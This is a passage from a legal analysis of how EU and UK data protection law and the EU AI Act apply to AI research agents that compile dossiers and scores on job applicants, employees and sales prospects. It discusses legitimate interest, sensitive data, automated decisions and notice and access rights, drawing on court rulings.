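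Timing is probably the weakest part of the recruiter's plan. The firm can reject most of the 200 from their CVs, so background checks, like Zalando's credit checks, can wait until they are needed. Interviews and practical tests are also better evidence of how someone works than anything an agent is likely to find.

The ranking also partly reflects how visible each applicant is online, which the firm did not ask about and which may have little to do with the job. An agent finds far more about someone who speaks at conferences and posts code than about someone who has spent ten years on confidential projects. Separate rules apply to automated ranking.

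Screening job applicants with an agent would probably pass the test if done as follows. The job advertisement tells applicants what the firm will check and where. The recruiter shortlists people from their applications, and the agent then examines only the finalists, confirming the required licence in the official register and their previous jobs on the professional profiles they linked to. If something does not match, the recruiter asks the candidate about it. The firm deletes the results on the unsuccessful finalists. The EDPB's certificate example supports the licence check directly and the other steps by analogy.

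The engineer who has not applied for a job is in a stronger position than these applicants, because she has not asked anyone to evaluate her and has not seen an advertisement. A recruiter who wants to approach her is in much the same position as a salesperson.

### A sales team enriches a list of prospects

A company that sells accounting software has a list of 5,000 finance managers, most of whom have never dealt with it. It asks an agent to "enrich" the list, sales jargon for adding information to each entry. The agent adds job titles, phone numbers, recent posts, hobbies, a description of each person's communication style and a suggested opening line. At up to $3 each, the profiles would cost at most $15,000. Adding job details would probably be lawful if the company is careful, but adding hobbies and personality would not.

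The sales team's interest has the clearest support in the GDPR itself. Under Recital 47, processing personal data for direct marketing may be regarded as serving a legitimate interest, and the CJEU accepted in the Dutch tennis case that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. The possible harm is also much smaller than in hiring. The worst likely result for a finance manager is an unwanted message, perhaps one that mentions her sailing, and she can stop such messages at any time.

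Recital 47 does not cover every kind of direct marketing, though. EU rules on electronic communications generally require a recipient's prior consent to marketing by email or text message, except when a firm markets similar products to its own customers. The consent rule does not apply to letters, and some countries have different rules for messages sent to people at work. According to the EDPB's 2024 draft, if the law forbids a message, the sender has no legitimate interest in collecting data to send it. A sales team that plans to email strangers must therefore check national law before it collects data on them.

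A pitch to a finance manager may not count as direct marketing, because the CJEU's definition refers to a commercial message that reaches a "consumer" directly and individually. A seller gains little by arguing this. It would escape the special right to object, but it would also lose the help of Recital 47, under which direct marketing may be regarded as a legitimate interest.

The tennis ruling helps sellers less on the necessity step than on the interest step, because the court suggested that the federation could have asked its members first. That alternative is weaker for sellers contacting strangers, since asking whether they would like a sales pitch is much like making one. But a salesperson does not need to know about a manager's hobbies to tell her about accounting software. Personal opening lines may well bring in more replies, but being useful is not enough to make the data necessary.

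The balance also depends on how the company uses the data. According to the EDPB's 2024 draft, a company that sends the same catalogue to all its existing customers who bought similar products may find legitimate interest fairly easy to justify. Under the same draft, the balance would hardly ever favour intrusive profiling, such as tracking people across several websites or services. An agent that gathers a person's posts from different platforms resembles such tracking, even if it does so only once. It also matters whether the person is already a customer. Most of these managers are not, and neither were the people the French phone shops contacted.

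Article 21 of the GDPR gives people an unconditional right to object to direct marketing, including any profiling connected with it. When someone objects to other processing based on legitimate interest, the controller can try to show compelling reasons to continue, but it can't do so for direct marketing. If the manager objects, she doesn't have to give a reason, and the company has to stop using her data for marketing.

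This right is often cited to justify sales dossiers, but it works badly with research agents. The manager can object only after she learns that the company has her data, usually from its first message. If the company then deletes everything about her, the agent may find her again when it next looks for finance managers and build a new profile. The company should therefore keep the minimum needed to recognise her, such as her name and employer on a do-not-contact list, and check the list before each search. Her objection also binds only the company that received it. If the vendor is a controller, it can keep researching her for other clients until she objects to the vendor too.

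The narrowest useful dossier contains the manager's name, employer and role, a business address or phone number that the employer publishes for such approaches, and one reason the employer might need the software. The agent takes these from company websites and public registers. It leaves out personal accounts and does not describe anyone's character. The company's first message explains where the data came from and offers an easy way to object. The company uses only the channels that national law allows without consent and, after a reasonable time, deletes the entries of people who show no interest. This would probably pass the test, although a data protection authority might still object to the number of people involved.

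### The results by step

Most entries under "Legitimate interest" in the table below rest on court rulings or on the GDPR's recitals. The entries for the other two steps are mostly inferences from guidance and from cases on older methods. Those on employees and applicants also depend on each country's employment law.

| Case | Legitimate interest | Necessity | Balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor checks a chief executive | Yes, in principle | Met for registers and business records, but not for family, home or health | Favours the investor on his business record and the chief executive on his private life |
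| Employer profiles a current employee | Only for a specific risk, such as breach of a non-compete clause | Not met by routine profiling, but possibly met by a single check after a concrete suspicion | Favours the employee, except perhaps for a narrow check under a policy she knows about |
| Recruiter ranks applicants | Yes, filling the post | Not met by dossiers on all 200, but met for essential qualifications of finalists | Favours applicants, unless the check is relevant to the job and announced in advance |
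| Sales team enriches a list of prospects | Yes, if the planned marketing is itself lawful | Not met for hobbies or personality, but probably met for role and business contact details | Favours the seller for a modest business profile until the prospect objects, and the prospect for anything more |

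## What extra limits apply to sensitive facts and to scores?

The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive facts (Article 9), the use of criminal records (Article 10), and decisions made without human involvement (Article 22). None of these articles lists legitimate interest as an exception. A recruiter whose narrow licence check on a finalist passes the legitimate-interest test could therefore still break the law if the agent also collected the finalist's medical history, or if an automated system rejected the finalist based on a score alone.

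### Health, beliefs, sexuality and criminal records

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership. It also covers genetic data, data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. The article lists ten exceptions. A controller needs one of them in addition to an ordinary legal ground under Article 6, as the EDPB confirms in its draft guidelines on scraping.

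Most of the exceptions cover matters such as medical care, public health, archives and legal claims, which have little to do with hiring or sales. The employment exception lets an employer do what employment law requires or specifically allows, such as recording sick leave in order to pay sick pay, but it does not let the employer find out whether an applicant has been ill. Explicit consent could work in theory, but applicants are hardly freer than employees to refuse it, and the ICO doubts that organisations using agents can obtain valid explicit consent unless people have a genuine choice. Dossier vendors are most likely to invoke the remaining exception, for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

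Under Article 10, a private company may process data on criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), the CJEU held that this data includes reports of an investigation or trial, even if nobody established that the person had committed the offence. Article 10 therefore applies when an investor's agent reads about a chief executive's trial for fraud, but not when it reads about his insolvency or a contract dispute. Whether the investor may use the report of the trial depends on national law.

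Article 10 also has no exception for facts the person has made public. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 adds one, but an ordinary court report would not qualify, because the person did not make those facts public.

### Guesses count too

The limits on sensitive data can apply even when an agent finds no sensitive fact stated outright. *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) concerned a Lithuanian conflict-of-interest law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare, among other things, the name of their spouse or partner. An ethics commission published much of the declaration online. OT, who ran such a body, refused to file one. The CJEU held that publishing the partner's name was processing of sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

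In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the court applied similar reasoning to a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. It held that customers' orders were health data even though the medicines needed no prescription and it was only probable that the customers were buying for themselves.

Critics of this approach say that almost anything can reveal something sensitive. A surname can suggest ethnicity, and a photograph can show a wheelchair or a headscarf. If Article 9 covered every staff directory, they argue, its stricter protection would lose its meaning. The objection has some force for a company that merely stores names, but a research agent is built to make deductions and may state them outright in its report. Paleka and colleagues' agent, for example, inferred from dates that one volunteer had had overlapping relationships, which arguably concerns the volunteer's sex life.

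The prohibition also covers wrong guesses. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the CJEU held that it applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the controller was looking for it. If an agent sees that the engineer ran a marathon for a cancer charity and writes that she has probably had cancer, the recruiter now holds health data about her, even if she has never had cancer and ran for a friend.

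Under the same judgment, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. An agent that records facts one by one can probably separate them, but one that saves entire social media pages for later analysis is less likely to be able to.

### What a person has "manifestly made public"

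Under the CJEU's ruling in the Meta case, visiting a dating site or a political party's page does not make the visitor's interest in it public. Pressing "Like" or "Share", or entering information on such a site, makes the data public only if the user has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. Someone who left an old account on its default settings has probably not made that choice.

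*Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024) limits how companies may use sensitive data even after a person has disclosed the sensitive fact in public. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned at a public panel discussion in Vienna that he was gay. The CJEU accepted that he might have made his sexual orientation manifestly public by doing so, but held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, obtained from outside websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising.

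These rulings concerned a social network, but their reasoning applies fairly easily to dossiers. If the engineer writes about her depression on an open blog under her own name, the exception probably covers the post. The recruiter must still show that using it is necessary for hiring her, which will rarely be possible. The post does not justify searching patient forums or leaked pharmacy records for more about her health.

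If she wrote under a pseudonym, she made the text public but took care not to connect the illness to her name. An agent that links the account to her name creates the sensitive information she withheld. No court seems to have decided this point, but it is hard to see how she could have chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, a link somebody else made.

Only the person concerned can make the information public for this purpose. If a cousin's post or a leaked file reveals that a volunteer's relative is in a psychiatric institution, the relative has not made that information public.

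### Can an agent stumble on sensitive data lawfully?

A search for someone's name may reveal their illness or religion even if the searcher wasn't looking for it. The CJEU considered this problem for search engines in *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. Among other things, the pages described one person's former role in the Church of Scientology and another's conviction for sexually assaulting children. The court held that Articles 9 and 10 apply to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google's duty arose when a person asked it to remove a link, so it did not have to check every page before indexing it.

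In its July 2026 draft, the EDPB accepts that companies that scrape the web to train AI can use the same reasoning, but only case by case and when the controller can demonstrate that four conditions are met. The table applies these conditions to two agents, one told to find out everything about the engineer and the other told only to confirm her licence in an official register and on her professional profile.

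| Condition in the draft | Agent told to find everything | Agent told to confirm a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The processing has relevant similarities with a search engine's | Not met, since it reads, selects and writes for one client | Doubtful, since it also works for one client |
| Sensitive data are only incidental and residual, never intended | Not met, since "everything" includes them | Met, if its instructions exclude them |
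| It is difficult or impossible to tell whether sensitive data are included, and so to avoid collecting them | Partly met before it opens a page, but not once it has read it | The same, though few pages are involved |
| The controller takes measures to stop the data from spreading | Not met if the client receives them | Met, if it drops the passage and keeps no copy |

The open-ended agent fails the second condition, whatever the answer to the others. The EDPB defines incidental data as data that the controller does not intend to process but that slip through despite its efforts to keep them out, so a firm that has made no such effort cannot call the data incidental. The third condition also fits a developer with a billion pages much better than a vendor with thirty. Nobody can read a billion pages, but the model processes each of the thirty closely enough to summarise it and can usually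 identify passages about an illness.

The narrow agent comes close to qualifying but is weakest on the first condition. A private hiring search does not serve the public's access to information, so a strict authority could conclude that the agent has too little in common with a search engine. By that reasoning, though, an HR assistant who types a finalist's name into Google and opens a page that mentions the finalist's church would also breach Article 9, and could not have prevented it. An authority would probably want to avoid that result, at least for a firm that had tried to keep sensitive data out.

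The draft also expects a controller to set the usual collection criteria and filters, leave out sites that typically hold sensitive data, delete any such data it collects anyway as soon as it notices, and keep checking that the filters work. These measures suit an agent well, but the filter has to act before the agent takes notes and gives a score. If a vendor only instructs the model to leave health out of the final report, the model may already have read about the illness, stored the page in its logs and lowered the engineer's score. Even with an early filter, the model may respond to a career gap that the illness caused. The ICO warns that an agent may infer sensitive data unrelated to its task and use them in a decision. Organisations should assess that risk and either restrict the agent or find a valid exception and tell people.

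The GDPR may be amended so that training AI on personal data counts as a legitimate interest. According to Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026), the Council, which represents EU governments, agreed to this in October but still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. Schrems's organisation noyb reads the Council's text as also covering the use of AI products. Even then, a presumption of legitimate interest would help a dossier vendor with Article 6 but not Article 9. The European Commission's original proposal did contain a separate exception for leftover sensitive data in AI systems, with conditions similar to the EDPB's.

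### When a score becomes a decision

Under Article 22, people have a right not to face decisions that software makes on its own, for example by profiling them, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

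A vendor that only supplies a score can still be making an automated decision. In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the CJEU held that the German credit agency SCHUFA made such a decision by calculating a person's score if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA had told her little about how it calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor. The CJEU reasoned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

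A vendor that scores job applicants is in much the same position as SCHUFA when its clients follow the scores closely. The vendor cannot know in advance which clients will do this, so it has reason to ask them or to forbid automatic cut-offs in its contract. Replacing the number with a phrase such as "weak fit" probably makes no difference, because a recruiter can follow a phrase just as closely.

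Dutch debt collectors already combine scores with online searches. After sampling agencies, the Dutch data protection authority warned in October 2026 of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment, as Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reports. The agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for debtors' contact, bank and business details and social media activity. Drimble's *Incassobureaus zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026) adds that the systems use people's place of residence, credit score and payment history to decide whom staff should approach first.

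Whether Article 22 covers such a ranking depends on what the ranking leads to. Being called a week earlier than someone else is probably not a significant effect, but being sued or refused a payment plan probably is. The authority wants a human employee who is accountable for the result to take part in every important decision. Place of residence also needs scrutiny, because in a segregated city it can act as a proxy for ethnic origin even if the file never mentions ethnicity.

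### An applicant who scores 42

Suppose an agent scores 200 applicants for an engineering job from 0 to 100, and the recruiter rejects everyone under 50. One applicant gets 42, and 129 others also score below 50.

The rejection clearly affects the applicant significantly, and Recital 71 of the GDPR gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. If the software sends the rejections by itself, Article 22 plainly applies even though the recruiter chose the threshold, because she chose it for everybody and no person has considered whether this applicant should be rejected.

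It would help little if the recruiter pressed the reject button herself. In its guidelines on automated decisions, the Article 29 Working Party required meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who clears 130 rejections in 15 minutes spends about seven seconds on each. She would also have to look at the application itself, not just the dossier, because the agent wrote both the dossier and the score, and any mistake in the dossier is likely to have affected the score.

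A more careful recruiter might read every application and use the score as one opinion. That would probably take the rejection outside Article 22, even if she usually agreed with the agent. How often she overrules the agent is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether she is really deciding. If she has never done so in 130 cases, an authority will be suspicious, but a reliable score would seldom need overruling.

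At many firms, the recruiter will sort the list by score, read from the top and stop when she has ten good candidates. She doesn't automatically reject everyone under 50, but an applicant who scored 42 still loses his chance because of his score, without anyone reading his application. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that this is also an automated decision, since the result depends almost entirely on the score.

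If Article 22 applies, the firm needs one of the three exceptions. The Working Party accepted that the contract exception might cover an employer who needs automated sifting to draw up a shortlist from tens of thousands of applications. That is harder to argue for two hundred applications, which a person could read in a few days. Consent works only if applicants can choose a human review without putting themselves at a disadvantage. If the score is based on special categories of data, Article 22 allows only explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

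### Explaining the 42

The applicant can also ask why he scored 42. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

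A language model will produce a fluent explanation for any score, such as "limited leadership experience". But it writes the explanation after the scoring, and the explanation may have little to do with what actually produced the number. If a recruiter only asked the agent to rate each person out of 100, nobody may be able to reconstruct why a particular person got 42.

The firm could test the score by running the same dossier several times. If the results ranged from 38 to 55, the applicant would have passed on some runs and failed on others, and to explain his rejection honestly the firm would have to admit that chance played a part. The firm could give a much better explanation if the agent graded five stated criteria with fixed weights and recorded the evidence for each. It could tell him, for example, that the agent found no evidence of the required certificate, and that he would have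 scored 57 with it. He could then send the certificate.

The Dutch data protection authority has put draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions out for consultation. In *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects closer scrutiny of what companies explain and how they explain it. It also sees open questions about whether explanations are feasible for complex or proprietary models.

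### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, covers some of the same practices. It classes systems intended for recruitment or for evaluating and monitoring workers as "high-risk". It exempts certain systems that pose little risk from this category, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. A vendor of scored dossiers for recruiters therefore can't use the exemption.

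These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new start date for the group of uses that includes employment is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

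From then on, the vendor will have to manage risks, document the system, state its accuracy, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The employer will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants and workers that it uses the system. Anyone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output will be able to ask the employer for an explanation. This right is wider than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies even if a human made the final decision. If a recruiter reads every application but relies on the score, the employer would still have to explain what part the score played.

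Whether a system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it for, so a general research assistant is not high-risk merely because a recruiter could misuse it. But a company that repurposes such a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A small firm that asks a general chatbot to rank 200 job applicants might become legally responsible for documenting and testing it as a recruitment product. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

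Vendors also have an incentive to sell early, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date until their design changes significantly. Agent vendors often replace the underlying language model, and they could lose the exemption if this counts as a significant change.

The Act's ban on "social scoring" has already applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. A job score based on ten years of forum posts about football and family life looks similar. The Act's recitals leave room for lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, so much depends on whether the dossier was lawful under the GDPR. A firm that fails the GDPR's balancing test may lose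 this defence as well. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendments also extend the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. This may help an employer or vendor check whether an agent gives lower scores to people of one ethnic origin, but it does not allow them to put anyone's ethnic origin in a dossier.

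The need for such checks is growing. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) finds that both employers and applicants are sharply increasing their use of AI in recruitment, for tasks ranging from writing job advertisements to video interviews by virtual recruiters.

### The looser British rule

The UK no longer prohibits fully automated significant decisions by default. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let companies make them on most legal grounds, including ordinary legitimate interest. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British firm could therefore automatically reject the applicant who scored 42, if the dossier behind the score was lawful and the firm offered him these safeguards.

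The old restrictions largely survive for sensitive data. If an automated decision relies even partly on special categories of data, the firm needs explicit consent, or a contractual or legal reason combined with a substantial public interest. If an agent infers that an applicant is ill and marks him down for it, this stricter rule applies even if the recruiter doesn't know. A firm also may not make such automated decisions if it relies on one of the "recognised" legitimate interests, which don't have to be balanced against the individual's interests.

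The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and requires companies to consider how far profiling determined the result. It is less certain than in the EU that a vendor's score can itself be the decision, because British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it. In January 2026 the ICO was still preparing a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

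The EU may move a little in the same direction, though probably less far. The Commission's proposal to amend the GDPR would also have rewritten Article 22. An early Council draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the omission.

Under the British rule, an applicant's protection depends mostly on asking for a review after the rejection, and many people may not know that they can. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* describes a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention, eight years after the GDPR gave it to them.

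## Must the person be told, and can they see, correct or erase the dossier?

The GDPR requires the controller to tell the person about the dossier, because a right to contest a score is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the dossier behind it. Article 13 covers data collected directly from the person, such as answers on an application form. Article 14 covers data from anywhere else, which includes nearly everything a research agent finds. Once people know about a dossier, they can ask to see it, have mistakes corrected, object to it and often have it erased. A firm that researches one named person can rarely avoid these duties, but the rights work less well if the agent writes a new file for each request and keeps none.

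### What the firm must tell her, and when

Under Article 14, the firm must tell the engineer who it is, why it is using her data and on what legal ground, including the legitimate interest it claims. It must list the categories of data, say who receives the data and how long it will be kept, and explain her rights. It must also name the source of the data and say whether that source was public.

The firm has to inform her within a reasonable period, and within a month at the latest. If it uses the data to contact her, it must inform her by its first message. If it passes the data to someone else, it must inform her by the time it first does so. This last deadline is awkward for vendors. If Nyne is a controller, it would have to inform the engineer by the time its client receives the briefing, often within a minute or so.

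The people a dossier has harmed are the least likely to hear about it. A recruiter who invites the engineer to apply can include the information in the invitation, but one who rejects her after reading the dossier must send her the same information within a month, has no other reason to write, and probably won't.

A general notice may not be enough. When the German university searched for an applicant's name, the courts held that it should have told him specifically that it was processing data about a criminal conviction. Orrick explains that the lower court required this even if the conviction was only a back-up reason for rejecting him. According to GÖRG, he was entitled to compensation because he had no chance to comment on what the university found. His comments might have mattered, since Reed Smith reports that a higher court later overturned the conviction. By this standard, a job advertisement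 that mentions "public sources" would not cover an open-ended search, because the firm cannot know in advance which categories of data the agent will find. The firm would have to write to the applicant again afterwards.

### When telling people takes too much effort

Article 14(5) excuses a controller from informing the person if they already have the information, or if providing it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A controller that relies on impossibility or disproportionate effort must protect people in other ways, including by publishing the information.

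In its July 2026 draft on scraping, the EDPB asks controllers to weigh the effort of telling people against the effect on them of not being told, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. It warns controllers not to rely routinely on this exception to the duty to inform unless they work on archives, research or statistics. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

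Two of its examples, both about training AI models, have different outcomes. In one, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from social media and forums, without direct identifiers, and has no way to contact the people who wrote them. In the other, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people. The table compares both examples with the engineer's dossier.

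| | Old forum posts | Closed group | Dossier on the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 | One, plus any relatives it mentions |
| Direct identifiers | None | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs | Full name and employer |
| Means of contact | None | Email | Usually a work email or professional profile |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Up to two years | Mixed |
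| Individual notice | Not required, if the developer publishes a notice | Required | Almost certainly required |

The agent may well find 15-year-old posts by the engineer, but their age doesn't make her harder to reach. The developer in the forum example also protects people by leaving out pages that identify them directly, which a dossier can't do because it consists of such pages. Compiling dossiers on many people does little to justify not telling them either. The software company with 5,000 finance managers on its list has as many people to inform as the developer with the closed group, but it was planning to contact them anyway.

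Notifying relatives is harder. The father who vanished from a volunteer's family home is also a data subject, but the firm may have no address for him. Looking for one would intrude on him further, and a letter could reveal that his child had applied for a job. A firm could reasonably call the effort of notifying him disproportionate, but it would be better to delete the passage about him.

### Bisnode and Experian

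The two main court disputes over notice concerned companies with millions of records. Bisnode, a business information company now called Dun & Bradstreet, copied data on sole traders from Poland's public registers and used it to produce reports. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the case affected more than 6 million people. Bisnode notified 682,000 of them, and more than 12,000 objected. If the remaining 5.3 million had been notified and had objected at the same rate, there would have been over 90,000 more objections.

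The Polish data protection authority, UODO, fined Bisnode about 943,000 zloty (€221,000) after finding that it had informed only the people whose email addresses it held. Bisnode argued that contacting the rest would take disproportionate effort. In December 2019 a Warsaw court rejected this argument for people who were still in business or had only suspended their business. According to the IAPP, the court held that the exception applies when informing people is almost impossible, not when it is expensive, and that a notice on Bisnode's website was not enough. Bisnode had to inform these people even though the registers it used were public.

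The court did annul the part of the order covering people who had closed their businesses, for whom Bisnode said it had no current addresses. It ruled that UODO should first have examined whether Bisnode's use of their data complied with the GDPR at all, including the duty to keep data accurate. It also annulled the fine, because it depended on the number of people affected. The Supreme Administrative Court dismissed Bisnode's appeal in September 2023, according to UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023). It held that the exception should generally serve public purposes such as statistics and research. UODO then had to reconsider the fine and its order on the former traders, but it appears not to have issued a new decision.

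The Warsaw court's point about missing addresses also applies to agents. If a firm says it cannot find a way to reach the person in a dossier, it should ask whether the dossier is up to date, or even about the right person.

In Britain, Experian's marketing business held profiles of about 51 million people, practically every adult. It combined each name and address with up to 13 recorded facts and predicted up to 370 further characteristics. In October 2020 the ICO ordered it to be more open about this profiling. Experian appealed, and in February 2023 the First-tier Tribunal largely agreed with the company. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Experian effectively wins appeal against ICO Enforcement Notice* (2023), the tribunal found that the ICO had "fundamentally misunderstood" the processing.

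But Experian lost on the issue of about 5.3 million people who had never received a privacy notice. The law firm Wiggin reports that the tribunal saw the considerable cost of informing them as a routine expense that Experian should have met over time. Conventus Law notes that the tribunal still gave Experian a more lenient order than the ICO had sought.

In *The Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024), the Upper Tribunal rejected all five grounds of the ICO's appeal. Most of the 51 million people could reach Experian's explanation through links in other privacy notices. The Upper Tribunal held that whether such links are enough is "a question of fact and degree", which the lower tribunal had been entitled to decide in Experian's favour. It also called the lower tribunal's decision "neither well-structured nor particularly well-reasoned", so the ruling is only weak support for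 relying on long chains of links.

The Polish and British rulings conflict less than they appear to, because most of Experian's data subjects had received a notice that led to the details, whereas Bisnode expected people to visit the website of a company they had no reason to know about. An applicant who receives a clear notice through the recruiter's application form is in a similar position to most of Experian's data subjects, while the engineer who has not applied is more like the 5.3 million. The First-tier Tribunal also considered Experian's profiles relatively innocuous, which few people would say of an open-ended hiring dossier.

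### Would notice defeat an investigation?

Article 14 gives a firm up to a month after it obtains the data to notify the person. Employers object that a fraud suspect who receives a notice can delete posts or warn accomplices, which is a good objection to notice before a search. But an agent finishes in minutes and can save copies of what it finds, so the firm will often have its evidence well before the deadline. The Article 29 Working Party goes further and advises employers to tell applicants beforehand, though an applicant who knows about a licence check cannot alter the register.

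For longer inquiries, Article 14(5) has another exception, quoted by Mondaq, that applies when notice would "seriously impair" the purpose of the processing. Suppose the insurer that suspects a claims handler of running a rival business wants to watch that business's website for six weeks. It could probably delay the notice until it confronts her, but would then have no reason to delay further. In the meantime it must protect her interests, and it should have a published policy telling staff that it investigates specific suspicions.

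Article 23 lets countries add their own exceptions. In the UK, for example, a firm need not give notice to the extent that doing so would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The CJEU ruled on such exceptions in 2013, under the GDPR's predecessor, after a Belgian professional body had hired private detectives to investigate estate agents. It held that countries may exempt detectives working for such a body from the duty to inform, but do not have to.

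These exceptions allow an employer to keep a search secret, but it still needs a legal ground for the search itself. The German employer that had detectives watch a supposedly sick employee lost because its suspicion was too weak. An employer with a well-founded suspicion can do more. The German law firm Loschelder (2025) argues that an employer who suspects an applicant of applying only to bring discrimination claims may ask other employers he has sued about his applications. A firm that secretly screens all 200 applicants because a few may be lying has no such suspicion, and it could still choose an engineer if it told them about the screening.

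### Seeing the dossier

Under Article 15, the engineer can ask any organisation whether it is processing her data and, if so, obtain a copy. She doesn't have to give a reason. The organisation normally has a month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests. It must tell her why it is processing the data, how long it will keep it and who has received it. In 2023 the CJEU held that people can generally insist on the recipients' names rather than just a category such as "business customers".

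She is also entitled to "any available information" about the source of data she did not supply herself. An agent can provide this more easily than a human researcher, because it can record the address of every page it opens and the date it opened it. The EDPB's scraping draft recommends publishing such details where possible. A vendor that deletes these records and keeps only the finished text may truthfully answer that no information about the source is available, but it would then struggle to show that it had checked the facts. KASPR, the French contact-details company, was at fault on both notice and access.

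When the firm provides the copy, it may leave out material that would harm other people, such as a relative's medical history, but it can't withhold the whole dossier for that reason.

*Vermutung der Benachteiligung schwerbehinderter Bewerber bei Verstoß gegen Förderpflichten* (2026), a judgment of the Munich labour court (ArbG München), applied the right of access to a rejected job applicant. The applicant, who had a severe disability, asked the employer for his data, but it refused to answer until his discrimination lawsuit was over. The court ordered the employer to give him a copy of his data and to disclose the recipients, the storage period and whether it had profiled him.

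He also claimed that the employer had googled him without telling him, but the court dismissed this as speculation. He had inferred it from the employer's references to earlier judgments that it believed concerned him, and anyone could find those judgments without searching for his name. An applicant who suspects a secret dossier would have the same difficulty proving it, so an access request is often the only practical way to find out, and it depends on the employer answering honestly and completely.

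The Munich court added that an internet search could in any event rest on legitimate interest. This helps employers, but the court gave almost no reasons and did not need the point to decide the case. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Orrick's reading of the Federal Labour Court, the higher court.

The applicant received €15,000 for discrimination but nothing for the refused access, because he had not shown that the refusal harmed him. German courts have disagreed about whether a refusal alone justifies compensation. In June 2025 the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) suspended two cases on the subject to wait for a CJEU ruling (*Mitteilung zu den Verfahren 8 AZR 308/24 und 8 AZR 4/25*, 2025). Suing can also cost more than it brings in. The employee whom the detectives had watched appealed unsuccessfully against his €1,500 award, and the Federal Labour Court ordered him to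 pay 94% of the costs of the final appeal.

### Correcting, erasing and objecting

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay and to have incomplete data completed. This is simple when the dossier lists a wrong degree or a namesake's conviction. The engineer can also require the firm to stop using a disputed fact while checking it. If the firm has already sent the dossier to a client, it must normally tell the client about the correction.

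An opinion is harder to correct than a fact. In 2017 the CJEU ruled on a case brought by an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an examination. It held that the examiner's comments were the trainee's personal data, but that he could not use data protection law to rewrite his wrong answers. He could have complained if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments did not reflect what the examiner thought. By the same reasoning, the engineer probably cannot demand a score of 9 because she disagrees with a 7. She can have the facts behind the score corrected, and a firm that kept the old score afterwards would be relying on a figure based on facts it knew were wrong.

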